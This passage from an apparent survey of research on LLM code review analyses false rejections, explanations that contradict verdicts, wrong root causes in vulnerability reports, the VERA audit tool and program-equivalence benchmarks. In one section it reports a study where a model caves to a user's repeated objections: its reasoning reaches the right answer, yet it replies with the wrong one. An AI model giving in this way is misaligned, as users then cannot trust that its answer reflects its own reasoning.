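| Model | HumanEval: verdict only | With reason | With reason and fix | MBPP: verdict only | With reason | With reason and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
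| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |

On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 43 of 164 correct programs when it gave only a verdict, and 120 when it also had to justify the verdict and fix the code. The number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0, so the added requirements made it more likely to reject both correct and buggy programs.

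Small differences in the table mean little. The paper reports results for the third prompt twice, the second time as the baseline for another experiment, and Claude's rate on HumanEval is 36.0% in one place and 46.0% in the other. This variation is too small to explain the jumps for GPT-4o and Llama.

The researchers suggest that asking for explanations makes models check the code more thoroughly. This is hard to reconcile with their prompts, which ask for the verdict first. GPT-4o wrote "no" before it began to explain, so something in the request itself must have made it stricter. One possible cause is that the third prompt asks for further work only if the answer is "no", which may make "no" seem like the expected answer.

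*RTLReviewBench*, the hardware benchmark, tested the order of reason and verdict on three models prone to rejecting correct designs. Putting the reason before the verdict raised their accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling them to trace the logic step by step but still give the verdict first tripled the length of their replies and lowered accuracy by a point. Doing both helped most, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. Asking for reasons therefore seems to help when the model writes them early enough to use them in reaching a verdict. Nobody has run the same comparison on the Python tasks.

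The hardware results also show that not all newer models have this problem. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct designs and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.3%, but GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9%. Across all twelve models there were 325 wrong rejections and 59 missed bugs.

#### What the invented faults look like

The Python study sorted 4,190 explanations of wrong rejections by the fault they claimed. Nearly half (48%) claimed a faulty algorithm or a missing step, often without giving an input that would make the code fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that isn't in the specification, 13% cited a boundary error, such as `<` where `<=` belongs, and 12% misread the specification. Complaints about speed or style were rare. Hardware reviewers also invented requirements, for example about timing or the style of a reset.

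A proposed fix lets researchers test whether a reported fault is real. If the fixed program behaves exactly like the original, the fault was invented. The researchers ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. They overturned a rejection if the original passed and the fix either changed nothing or broke something. On MBPP, the average rate of wrong rejections fell from 69.0% to 28.9%. The method's weakness is that it needs the benchmark's tests, and anyone who has those can run the original program on them without asking a model.

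### The right symptom and the wrong cause

A model that rejects most code will also reject most buggy code, and its explanation may have little to do with the bug. For each correct rejection under the third prompt, GPT-4o compared the explanation with the dataset's labels for the type of bug and the visible symptom. The explanations named the right symptom in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, but the right type of bug in only 38% (Gemini on QuixBugs) to 75% (Claude on MBPP).

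A reviewer might correctly report that `largest` returns 0 for `[-3, -1]` instead of -1, but wrongly say that this happens because the loop skips the last number. A programmer who trusted this review would rewrite the loop and still have the bug, which is in the line `best = 0`.

The study's own example is less clear-cut. The function counts the digits of a number. The paper prints the explanation without the code, but the function is presumably close to this:

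```python
def count_Digit(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 12:
        n //= 10
        count += 1
    return count
```

The bug is in the condition `n != 12`, where the 12 should be 0, and the data label it as a misused value. The model's explanation pointed to this condition and said that the loop should continue until the number is 0, but it described the fault as missing logic. The explanation therefore counts as a mismatch, although a programmer could easily have fixed the code from it.

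The symptom counts as correct, but this is more doubtful. According to the explanation, the loop stops too early on all three test inputs. This is true of 12345, which shrinks to 12 after three passes, so the function returns 3 instead of 5. But 11223305 shrinks to 112, 11, 1 and then 0, without ever equalling 12. If the code is as shown above, the function runs forever on that input and the third.

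The gap between symptoms and causes comes partly from the labels. Symptom labels such as "incorrect output" are so broad that nearly any complaint about a buggy function will match one. The six bug types are narrow, so a good diagnosis can be put in the wrong one. Explanations matched 81% of the time when the bug was missing logic, but less than half the time when the code had excess logic.

*RTLReviewBench* graded explanations more loosely and reports a much better result. Two LLM judges accepted an explanation if it at least partly identified the real defect, and a third model settled disagreements. By this standard, 94% of the correct detections had a correct reason. The models and the code were also different, so the grading can't account for the whole difference. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained only 41%. Two stronger models,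 GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, also made this kind of mistake. Both flagged a design with a faulty reset, but they blamed legal syntax and never mentioned the reset.

### A verdict that contradicts its reasons

The Python study also measured how often an explanation contradicted its verdict. GPT-4o judged only whether the two agreed, not whether the code was correct. For four of the models, the paper reports the number of contradictions and the share of these in which the model approved the code while describing faults in it. The third column below is calculated from those two figures. The last column is a rough estimate, obtained by dividing the third column by the number of "yes" verdicts implied by the model's error rates.

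| Model | Contradictions | "Yes", but the reasons describe faults | Share of all "yes" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 114 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 129 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 72 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 4 | 1% |

GPT-4o usually contradicted itself the other way, by rejecting code that its explanation went on to approve. Claude's contradictions were more evenly split.

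No count exists of how often a model finds a real bug and then declares the code correct. The contradictory approvals come closest, but they can also include correct programs that a model approved while describing a fault that wasn't there. Llama did this at least 25 times, since it had 72 contradictory approvals but approved only about 47 buggy programs under the two prompts that asked for reasons. For the other models, the two cases can't be separated at all.

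*RTLReviewBench* found fewer contradictions. In 15 replies, a model gave its verdict, worked through the logic and concluded the opposite. If the 15 come from the main test of twelve models on 228 designs each, that is about 0.5% of replies. Gemma 4 answered "correct" for a circuit that should output 1 when its two inputs agree (XNOR), then wrote that the circuit did the reverse (XOR) and was buggy. When the models had to give their reasons before the verdict, they got all 15 right.

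#### Sound reasoning under pressure

Putting the reasons before the verdict doesn't always prevent a contradiction. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) studies reasoning models whose chain of thought reached the right answer just before they gave a wrong one. Its questions cover general knowledge, academic subjects and school maths, but not code, so its rates don't show how often this happens in code review.

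Each question began a conversation in which the user objected eight times without offering new evidence. In one case, Qwen3-32B was asked where in the throat tonsil tissue is found, and the user later asked, "Are you sure?" The model's reasoning gave C as the answer and described its first answer as correct, but its reply was D.

When Qwen3-32B first abandoned a correct answer, its reasoning still concluded the right answer 51% of the time on general knowledge questions and 50% on academic ones. With its reasoning mode off, the figures were 13% and 15%. But the model also gave in more often with reasoning mode off, on 30% of the general knowledge questions against 12% with it on. Multiplying the two rates for those questions, right reasoning was followed by a wrong answer on about 6% of them with reasoning mode on and 4% with it off, a much narrower gap than 51% against 13%.

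An LLM judge read only the conclusion of each chain of thought, so "right reasoning" here means reasoning with a correct conclusion, though some of its steps may have been false. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the first on 86% of the contradictory cases it checked and mostly abstained on the rest.

The researchers also tried to fix the mismatch by regenerating the answer to match the conclusion of the reasoning. On the multiple-choice questions, this did more harm than good. They suggest this is because the reasoning written under pressure contains the user's wrong answer as well as the right one. In code review, a developer who insists that a flagged bug is intended behaviour puts the same kind of pressure on the model. It is an open question whether the model would then keep its diagnosis but drop its verdict.

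### Expert labels and automatic scorers

Most figures for reviews depend on an LLM judge's reading of the explanations. In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well automatic scorers judge reasoning about code. Their benchmark, published in April, has 732 chains of thought that experts labelled correct or incorrect.

| Task | Model | Chains | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
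| Write a function for a real project | DeepSeek-R1 | 230 | 160 (70%) |
| Fix a reported problem in a real project | DeepSeek-R1 | 111 | 90 (81%) |
| Summarise what a method does | GPT-4o | 139 | 27 (19%) |
| Decide whether a program has a bug | GPT-4o | 252 | 99 (39%) |

The labels for the first two tasks come from an earlier study. For the other two, three experts labelled each chain independently and discussed the roughly 4% on which they disagreed. For bug detection, they required a chain to acknowledge every bug that affects the program's behaviour, describe the order of execution correctly, and reach one clear verdict tied to the defect's location. The chain also couldn't rely on unstated assumptions about libraries or inputs.

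#### Right verdicts with wrong chains

The paper doesn't report how often a right verdict came with a wrong chain, or the reverse. For bug detection, though, its statistics allow a good estimate. Li and colleagues measured how well each scorer's marks tracked the chain labels and, separately, the correctness of the verdicts. They used two measures of association, Somers' D and Spearman's ρ. When the outcome is simply right or wrong and no two marks are tied, these are related by

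ρ = √3 × D × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of items that are right. The scorer ReCEval can serve as a check. On the chain labels its D was −0.0896, and 153 of the 252 chains were correct, so the formula gives ρ = −0.0758, exactly the published value. On the verdicts, D was −0.0843 and ρ was −0.0539, which gives a p of about 0.837. (The equation also allows 0.163, but the paper's other scores rule that out.) This means GPT-4o got about 211 of the 252 verdicts right.

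There were 211 right verdicts but only 153 correct chains, so at least 58 of the right verdicts (27% of them) came with a wrong chain. The share can't exceed 47%, because there were only 99 wrong chains. At most 41 correct chains ended in a wrong verdict, and possibly none did. The strict rule about tying the verdict to the defect probably kept that number low.

The same comparison fails for the 230 functions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Each of the seven scorers has the same result, to four decimal places, on the chain labels and on the correctness of the code. Either the code was correct exactly when the reasoning chain was, or the paper used one set of labels for both. The second seems more likely, since the paper opens with an example of correct code from faulty reasoning.

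#### Judging by plausibility

Li and colleagues examined in detail three existing scorers, ReCEval, SocREval and CaSE, all designed for general reasoning such as arithmetic and common sense. With the midpoint of each scale as the pass mark, the scorers were wrong in 1,069 of roughly 2,200 judgements, which is close to guessing. They passed 709 incorrect reasoning chains (63% of the incorrect ones) and failed 360 correct chains (34% of the correct ones).

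One of the passed chains was for a function that should reset Python's logging system while a program is running. The second of the chain's ten steps was to call `logging.shutdown()` to flush and close all the handlers, the objects that send log messages to a file or the screen. The call does close them, but according to Python's documentation it is meant for when the program exits, and the program shouldn't use logging afterward. The experts therefore labelled the chain incorrect. CaSE, which checks whether each step is relevant and follows from the ones before, marked all ten steps as correct and gave the chain 3 out of 3. SocREval, which writes its own solution and then compares the chain with it, gave it 4 out of 5.

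A reader can't spot the mistake from the wording of that chain and has to know the library or look it up. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) lists three main kinds of error in a code-reasoning agent's answers: unwarranted assumptions about library behaviour, false assumptions about what the code means, and failure to consider everything the answer depends on.

CaSE wrongly failed some chains because of how it combined step scores. In one correct chain, it marked 16 of the 18 steps as fully correct. The other two "steps" were section headings, and their scores of zero lowered the whole chain's score to 1 out of 3.

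Li and colleagues built their own scorer, in which GPT-4o-mini can search the web to check technical claims. A second stage lowers the score if the chain ignores an ambiguity in the task. The scorer gave the logging chain 0.33 out of 1, citing the documentation. The search mattered more than the second stage. Without it, the scorer did no better than chance on the chains for fixing problems in real projects. Even with search, given one correct and one incorrect chain from the same task, the scorer rated the correct one higher only 64% to 72% of the time, depending on the task.

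## Vulnerability reports with right verdicts and false reasons

A false reason can do more damage in a security report than in an ordinary code review, because a developer is likely to patch the line that the report blames. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, give the example of a C function that removes an entry from a cache. Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

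```c
void cache_remove(cache_t *cache, int key) { /* removes key from index only */ ... }

void evict_entry(cache_t *cache, int key) {
    entry_t *e = cache_lookup(cache, key);
    if (!e) return;
    cache_remove(cache, key);    /* removes entry e */
    if (--e->refs == 0) {
        free(e->name);
        free(e);
    }
    audit_log("evicted %d: %s", key, e->name);
}
```

`e` points to a record that holds a name and a counter, `refs`, of how many parts of the program still use the record. A C program has to release memory itself by calling `free`. When the counter reaches zero, the function frees the name and the record, and then its last line reads `e->name` from the freed memory. This bug is called a use-after-free.

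The model correctly reported a use-after-free but wrongly claimed that `cache_remove` frees `e` and that the next line, which reads `e->refs`, is therefore the faulty one. `cache_remove` only takes the key out of an index. The outdated comment beside the call, "removes entry e", misled both the model and an LLM judge, which accepted the explanation. A developer who trusted the report might move the counter check above `cache_remove` and leave the real bug in the last line.

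### Three memory states

Hu and colleagues describe such bugs with three states. A piece of memory starts as NULL, becomes ALLOC when the program allocates it, and becomes FREED when the program frees it. All pointers to the same memory share its state. Three common bugs then have short definitions:

- A use-after-free is any access to memory in the FREED state.
- A double free is a call to `free` on memory that is already FREED.
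- A memory leak occurs when no pointer leads to the memory any more but its state is still ALLOC.

The table follows `e` through a call in which the counter drops to zero.

| Step | True state | State according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| `cache_lookup` returns `e` | ALLOC | ALLOC |
| `cache_remove` runs | ALLOC | FREED |
| The function reads `e->refs` | ALLOC | FREED (reported as the bug) |
| `free(e)` runs | FREED | step missing |
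| `audit_log` reads `e->name` | FREED (the real bug) | step missing |

The verdict is right, but the account goes wrong at the second step and never reaches the real bug.

### Earlier studies of reasons and verdicts

Researchers noticed this problem in much older models. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) scored eight models' reasons separately from their verdicts, using a reference reason written for each of 228 code samples. A reason counted as correct if at least two of three automatic comparisons matched it to the reference. One comparison relied on GPT-4's judgment, which was right for 48 of the 50 reasons that the researchers checked by hand.

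One code sample copies a string of up to 31 characters into a buffer of 129 bytes and replaces each `&` with the five characters `&amp;`. A string of 26 ampersands becomes 130 characters, which overflows the buffer. Google's codechat-bison correctly reported an overflow but attributed it to a missing check on the input's length. The code does check the length, a few lines above the copying loop.

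All the models also sometimes gave right reasons with wrong verdicts. Google's chat-bison wrote that a function filtered `;` out of a command but not `|`, `$` or `&&`, and that command injection was therefore possible. It then concluded that the code was safe from command injection.

In *To Err is Machine*, Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had three raters read 300 replies in which one of 14 models called a function vulnerable. The raters found errors in 56% of the replies. The most common error was misreading a check that makes the code safe, such as a test for a null pointer. Of the 159 replies that explained such checks, 80 got them wrong. Steenhoek and colleagues didn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones, so these figures include replies that raised false alarms.

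The raters could be wrong too, as in their example of misunderstood arithmetic. GPT-4 warned that a multiplication could exceed 32 bits. The paper calls this a false alarm because it calculates the largest possible product, 0x7fff × 0x7fff × 8, as 0xfff80008, which fits. (The paper prints each 0x7fff with an extra f.) But the product is 8,589,410,312, about twice the largest 32-bit number, and 0xfff80008 is what remains after it wraps around. GPT-4 was right about the arithmetic, whether or not an attacker could exploit the overflow.

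### How many right verdicts have the wrong cause

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the best-supported rate in *Beyond True or False*. They gave ten models the vulnerable and patched versions of code from 114 real vulnerabilities, with two prompts, which produced 4,560 replies. Each vulnerability had a reference account of its root cause, based on the patch and the developers' discussions and checked by people. GPT-5 then judged whether the model had named the same cause.

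Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with the wrong cause. The share was 34.6% when the prompt contained only the code and its context, and 26.1% when it also named the type of weakness to look for. For Grok-4, one of the stronger models, the share was 30.5% with the first prompt. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a function as vulnerable but gave a call to `sprintf` as the cause. The bug was in a call to `strncpy`, which its explanation described as "good practice".

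GPT-5's judgements were fairly accurate. Experts who checked 400 of them disagreed with 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches. If those error rates also apply to the correct verdicts, the 30.3% mismatch rate falls only to about 29%. Having a reference cause probably helped, since the judge in the cache example had only the code and a plausible explanation.

The share of flawed explanations is probably higher than 30.3%, for two reasons. GPT-5 checked only the root cause, so an explanation with the right cause could still contain false steps. Also, only 2,280 of the replies were about vulnerable code, so the 2,394 correct verdicts must include some "safe" verdicts. A correct "safe" verdict has no root cause to get wrong, so the share of flawed explanations among correct "vulnerable" verdicts is probably higher.

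Lu and colleagues' hand-read sample of 400 replies also contained 14 with right reasoning and a wrong label, all about patched code. Matches made up half of that sample but less than half of all replies, so 14 in 400 isn't a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

### The audit of use-after-free reports

Hu and colleagues began with an audit in which two security experts read the explanations that four models wrote for 64 pairs of functions from SVEN, the dataset that Steenhoek and colleagues had used. Each pair has one version with a use-after-free and one patched version. The table gives percentages.

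| Model | Right verdicts | Named the right type | Flagged both versions | Cited outside knowledge | Made unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 16 | 44 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 13 | 33 | 0 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46 | 3 | 58 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59 | 13 | 42 | 44 | 34 |

Guessing would get half of the verdicts right, so none of the models did much better than chance. They did worse at naming the type of vulnerability. GPT-5.5 flagged 49% of the patched functions, and its accuracy implies that it flagged about 69% of the vulnerable ones. It named use-after-free for only 16% of the vulnerable functions, so roughly three quarters of its correct "vulnerable" verdicts didn't name the right type. The same calculation gives a similar share for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 80% for Claude and about 95% for Gemma.

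An unverifiable claim is about something outside the code the model was given. For example, Claude said the kernel function `disk_seqf_stop` was safe because its caller always passes valid data by convention. This may be true, but the given code doesn't show it, so the explanation is unsupported.

#### Where the 60% comes from

According to the paper's abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The paper doesn't show how this figure was calculated, and the table doesn't report claims separately for correct verdicts.

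Only Claude cited outside knowledge often, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. Assuming one claim per answer, about 27% of its answers contained a wrong outside claim. Another 34% made unverifiable claims. If no answer did both, the total is 61%, which may be the source of the figure. But this total covers all of Claude's answers, right and wrong, and the same calculation gives at most 21% to 28% for each of the other three models. Other numbers in the text don't match the table either. For example, the text gives the share of pairs with both versions flagged as up to 80%, but the table's highest value is 58%.

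One of Hu and colleagues' examples of a wrong claim is doubtful. Claude flagged both the vulnerable and the patched versions of `kvm_ioctl_create_device` and cited CVE-2019-6974, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Hu and colleagues object that this entry describes a reference-counting defect and not a use-after-free, but the catalogue describes a reference-counting error in this function that leads to a use-after-free. The citation therefore fits the vulnerable version and is wrong only for the patched one. It still suggests that the model recognised the function instead of working out the bug from the code.

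Lu and colleagues' 30.3% is a safer figure to quote than the 60%, although it measures something narrower.

### A record that a script can check

Hu and colleagues also built VERA, a tool that audits explanations without a reference answer. The model fills in a structured record instead of writing free text. The record lists the pointers and memory operations in the code, the changes of state along each path, a finding for each type of weakness, and the verdict. VERA then checks the record in eight stages.

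| Stage | What VERA checks | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The record lists the variables and operations in the code, with none invented or missing | Script |
| 2. Assumptions | No claim depends on something outside the code | LLM |
| 3. Paths | Each step belongs to a path that the record has declared | Script |
| 4. Dead code | No step is in code that can't run, such as a block under `if (0)` | Script |
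| 5. Coverage | The trace includes every listed operation on the variables it follows | Script |
| 6. State changes | Each operation has the right effect and comes in the right order | Script |
| 7. Aliases | Pointers to the same memory have the same state | LLM |
| 8. Verdict | The state changes, findings and verdict agree | Script and LLM |

In the record for `evict_entry`, stage 1 catches the missing calls to `free` and the missing read in the last line. Stage 2 catches the assumption about `cache_remove`, and stage 6 catches the false change from ALLOC to FREED.

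The scripts always give the same result for the same record, which an LLM judge may not. They work on a fragment of source code without compiling it, so they can't track memory through functions outside the fragment. Passing all eight stages doesn't prove a verdict correct the way a verifier's proof would.

#### Planted errors

To test VERA, Hu and colleagues planted errors in records by Claude Sonnet 5, for example by deleting a step, adding a variable that doesn't exist or reversing the verdict. This gave 2,768 altered records covering five types of weakness. For comparison, LLM judges checked the same records with instructions for the same eight stages. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each method caught in the six stages that rely mainly on scripts, as a range over the five types. The last column shows how often Mistral wrongly flagged a record whose error was planted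 for a different stage.

| Stage | VERA | GPT-4.1 | Mistral Large | Mistral Large, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 53–68 | 53–75 | 98–100 | 0–2 |
| Paths | 100 | 68–75 | 99–100 | 9–26 |
| Dead code | 44–91 | 20–35 | 100 | 15–22 |
| Coverage | 59–71 | 10–44 | 94–100 | 0–1 |
| State changes | 100 | 0–50 | 100 | 0–1 |
| Verdict | 100 | 86–100 | 89–100 | 14–19 |

VERA almost never raised a false alarm in this test and clearly beat GPT-4.1 on most stages. Hu and colleagues argue that scripts are better at noticing what is missing from a record, and that Mistral scored well only because it flagged too much. Mistral did flag too much on paths, dead code and verdicts. But on scope and coverage, where something is often missing, it caught nearly every error with almost no false alarms, while VERA missed about a third or more. (The text gives VERA 91.5% on coverage, but no value in the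 table is above 71%.) The structured record may therefore help as much as the scripts do.

A perfect score on paths is also unsurprising, because the planted error is a step on an undeclared path and the script checks for that. Hu and colleagues respond that such errors occur naturally. Three LLM judges listed the flaws in 3,000 unaltered records without seeing the eight categories, and nearly all of the flaws fitted those categories. This supports the categories but doesn't measure VERA's accuracy on natural errors.

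The low rate of false alarms has a similar weakness. The researchers preferred to plant errors in records that VERA had already passed, and otherwise used records where it had raised only minor warnings. False alarms would matter in the records that VERA flagged before anyone altered them, but the paper reports no human check of those.

### Equal error rates for right and wrong verdicts

Hu and colleagues then ran VERA on unaltered records from six models. It raised flags about equally often whether the verdict was right or wrong.

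| Stage | Flagged when the verdict was right (%) | Flagged when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 51 | 48 |
| Paths | 23 | 22 |
| Coverage | 31 | 31 |
| State changes | 39 | 39 |
| Verdict | 64 | 59 |

They conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. This may be true, but the design of the test would make the rates similar anyway. Judging by the table, the models in the audit gave both versions of a function the same verdict in roughly 70% to 76% of pairs. In each of those pairs, one verdict is right and the other is wrong. Because the two versions differ by only a few lines, a model is likely to make the same mistakes in both records. Verdicts close to chance also make the rates similar. For resources that a program fails to release, the six models flagged 75% of the real bugs and 73% of the safe functions. Most of the right verdicts there are luck, so there is little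 reason to expect their explanations to be better than those for the wrong verdicts.

The flags may also reflect how well a model fills in the form. The verdict stage flagged 50% to 69% of records, depending on the model. In the free-text hardware reviews, the reasons contradicted the verdict in only about 0.5% of replies. The three LLM judges that listed flaws in the 3,000 records disagreed widely about how often this flaw occurred, reporting 152, 422 and 2,205 cases.

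In one flagged record, for `disk_seqf_stop`, Claude set a pointer to NULL, used it in the next step, and marked the null-pointer item as SATISFIED. VERA counted this as a contradiction because SATISFIED is supposed to mean that the code is safe in this respect. But a model could easily take it to mean that the conditions for the bug are met, in which case the record would be consistent apart from the label. The paper's own labels also vary. Its figure marks a weakness as IDENTIFIED, while its list of error types uses VIOLATED. Renaming the labels and rerunning the models would show how many contradictions come from misread labels.

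### The judge that missed 86.8%

Hu and colleagues report that an LLM judge reading free-text explanations found no error in 86.8% of the cases where VERA's scripted stages found one. They treat these as errors the judge missed, which is right only if VERA's flags are correct.

VERA also finds errors in nearly every case. In another comparison, VERA and a stricter LLM judge both found errors in the same 91% of cases, so VERA flagged at least that many. The human raters in Steenhoek and colleagues' study found no error in 44% of explanations by much weaker models. They applied a different standard to free text, but the gap is large enough to suggest that VERA counts some faults that an expert would ignore. This also weakens another finding in the paper, that VERA found errors in 98% of the records for 103 safe functions that all six models had wrongly called vulnerable.

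The judge and VERA also read different texts. According to the paper's description of the setup, the judge read the model's free-form explanation, while VERA read a record that the model had filled in separately. The free-form explanation may not have contained the error that VERA found. However, the paper is inconsistent about this, because its discussion of `disk_seqf_stop` says the judge passed "the same" record.

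The 86.8% figure is hard to reproduce. Based on the paper's table of agreement between VERA and this judge, the miss rate is at most 59% to 78% of flagged cases, depending on which model served as the judge. The 86.8% may be a share of individual flags instead of whole explanations.

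## Program equivalence: turning explanations into checkable claims

Programmers often replace working code with a shorter, faster or safer version. This is acceptable only if the two versions are equivalent, meaning they give the same result on every allowed input. One differing result proves that they are not equivalent, but there are usually too many inputs to prove equivalence by testing them all. Even a function of two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion.

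This C function, adapted from an example in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, looks for a character in a string from a given position onwards:

```c
int find(char *s, char goal, unsigned start) {
    unsigned n = strlen(s), i = start;
    while (s[i] != 0 && i < n) {
        if (s[i] == goal) return i;
        i++;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The second version swaps the two loop conditions to `i < n && s[i] != 0`. C evaluates the left side of `&&` first and skips the right side if the left is false. The string "cat" fills four bytes, including the closing zero. With `start = 10`, the original reads `s[10]`, outside the string, which can crash the program. The second version stops before reading anything because 10 is not less than 3.

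Gemini 2.5 Pro called the two versions equivalent. It correctly described what each loop does when `i` reaches the string's length, then concluded that both cover "the exact same range of indices". That is true if `start` is no greater than the length, but the explanation leaves out larger values.

A test could easily miss the difference too. If the stray read doesn't crash the program, the loop ends anyway and both versions return -1.

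### What the models go by

In *EquiBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, 400 in each of six categories. Half the pairs in each category are equivalent, so guessing scores 50%.

| Category | How the equivalent programs differ | Best model (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A compiler removed code that has no effect | 68.8 | 47.9 |
| CUDA (code for graphics chips) | Loops and memory use are reorganised | 62.3 | 52.4 |
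| x86-64 assembly | A search program found faster instructions | 84.5 | 65.8 |
| Python, algorithms | Two people solved the same contest problem | 84.2 | 67.3 |
| Python, renaming | Variables have new names | 91.5 | 76.4 |
| Python, both | Different solutions with renamed variables | 83.2 | 67.0 |

The definition of equivalence also varies, and each prompt includes the one that applies. For CUDA it ignores rounding errors, while for C it requires the program states to match at every corresponding point.

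OpenAI's o3-mini had the best overall score, 78.0%, but it dates from January 2025, so these results describe an old generation of models. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later o4-mini scored 91% in the renaming category, compared with 88.2% for o3-mini, and 82% in the algorithms category, compared with 84.2%.

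Some errors suggest that models judge equivalence by how alike two programs look. On CUDA, o3-mini recognised only 27.5% of equivalent pairs but 90.5% of inequivalent pairs. The two programs in an equivalent pair look very different after the reorganisation. The inequivalent pairs come from unrelated programs, so a model could reject them without working out what either program does.

The opposite error appeared when the code looked almost the same. o3-mini correctly judged two programs that multiply a matrix by a vector to be equivalent. Li and colleagues then deleted one of the two instructions that make parallel threads wait for each other, which lets a thread read data before another has written it. They also tried deleting the other one. o3-mini still judged both broken versions equivalent, and gave the right verdict and an accurate explanation only after a hint about the missing instruction.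 This is a single pair of programs, so it doesn't show how often the error happens.

Sun and colleagues found a weaker effect of code similarity for o4-mini. The model answered "yes" more often when the two programs had more similar code, even after adjusting for difficulty, length, language and the correct label, but the label mattered far more. Difficulty had a clearer effect. o4-mini accepted 5.5% of inequivalent pairs as equivalent on the easiest contest problems and 33.3% on the hardest.

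### Naming the change that matters

A yes-or-no answer about program equivalence doesn't show whether the model found the difference between the programs. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) asked models for both the answer and the difference. They applied one to five automatic edits to short Python programs, such as renaming a variable or swapping `and` with `or`. In each inequivalent pair, exactly one edit changed the program's behaviour. The models judged 4,500 pairs, then picked the type of edit responsible from a list of nine for the 2,250 inequivalent ones.

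Qwen3-235B scored 99.7% on judging equivalence and 93.5% on naming the edit, while Mistral-Small-24B scored 94.7% and 54.4%. Mistral misjudged equivalence on 238 pairs. Even if all 238 were inequivalent, it correctly rejected 2,012 pairs but named the right edit for only 1,225, so at least 39% of its correct rejections came with a wrong diagnosis. Its diagnoses were right 94% of the time after one edit and about 35% after five.

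The second task's prompt tells the model that the programs differ, so a wrong diagnosis there doesn't prove that an explanation written with the verdict would have been wrong. Still, a model that can't name the edit when asked is unlikely to have explained it correctly.

Without a chain of thought, Qwen3 judged 88.0% of the pairs correctly but named the right edit for only 43.5% of the inequivalent ones. With a chain of thought, it judged 99.6% of the pairs correctly and named the right edit for 93.5% of the inequivalent ones.

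### When the label is wrong

In an August 2026 study, Sun and colleagues read o4-mini's reasoning on pairs of human-written contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. They labelled two solutions equivalent if both had passed the contest's tests, and inequivalent if one had failed. o4-mini judged 900 pairs three times each, and its answers varied between runs on 162 of them. On 81 pairs it disagreed with the label at least twice. A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning fixed nine of these, and they sorted the other 72 by cause.

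| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong knowledge, for example of a library function | 17 |
| Premature conclusion | 11 |
| Semantic misunderstanding | 6 |
| Missed implementation detail | 21 |
| Model right, label wrong | 17 |

In a premature conclusion, the model recognises that both programs use a similar algorithm and stops there. In a semantic misunderstanding, the model goes wrong later in its reasoning. In one case, o4-mini noticed that two pointers move left in one program and right in the other, but wrongly concluded that this changes the result. The largest group of explanations gets the general idea right but misses a detail. For example, two programs collected the prime factors of a number, but o4-mini overlooked that only one divided out each factor as it went.

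In four of the last 17 cases, o4-mini had found a real input on which two programs labeled equivalent differ. In the other 13, the contest problem allowed several correct answers, so two accepted programs could print different outputs. The prompt defined equivalence as the same output for every input, and by that definition o4-mini was right.

These corrections roughly halve the model's error rate on pairs labelled equivalent. It had rejected 35 of the 360 pairs, or 9.7%. All 17 label problems seem to be among those 35, because in each the model's explanation supported a "not equivalent" verdict. Without them, 18 errors remain, or about 5%.

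The true error rate could still be higher than 5%. Sun and colleagues read only the disagreements, so they couldn't find pairs where the model agreed with a wrong label. For the same reason, they warn against treating 17 as the dataset's rate of label errors.

Wrong labels also distort counts of right verdicts with flawed explanations and wrong verdicts with sound ones. If the label is wrong, a right verdict with a sound explanation looks wrong, and a wrong verdict with a flawed explanation looks right. Anyone counting either combination should first recheck the labels in that group, which is usually small enough to read by hand.

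Other datasets have the same problem. *CodeWalk* (2026) describes a recheck of a published set of Java methods with two kinds of generated tests. Both kinds confirmed a difference for only 159 of the 852 pairs labelled inequivalent. The other pairs may still differ, since the tests may have missed an input that separates them. The evidence against the labels of BigCloneBench, a widely used collection of similar code, is more decisive, because most of the sampled pairs labelled as matching gave different results when run.

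### Certificates for patches

One way to get better explanations is to make the model fill in a form. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) does this for patches, which are changes to a project's code. Two patches count as equivalent if they pass and fail the same tests in the project. This is a weaker condition than equivalence on all inputs, but running the tests is enough to check it.

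The model can read the whole project but can't run it. The form, which they call a certificate, requires:

- what each patch changes
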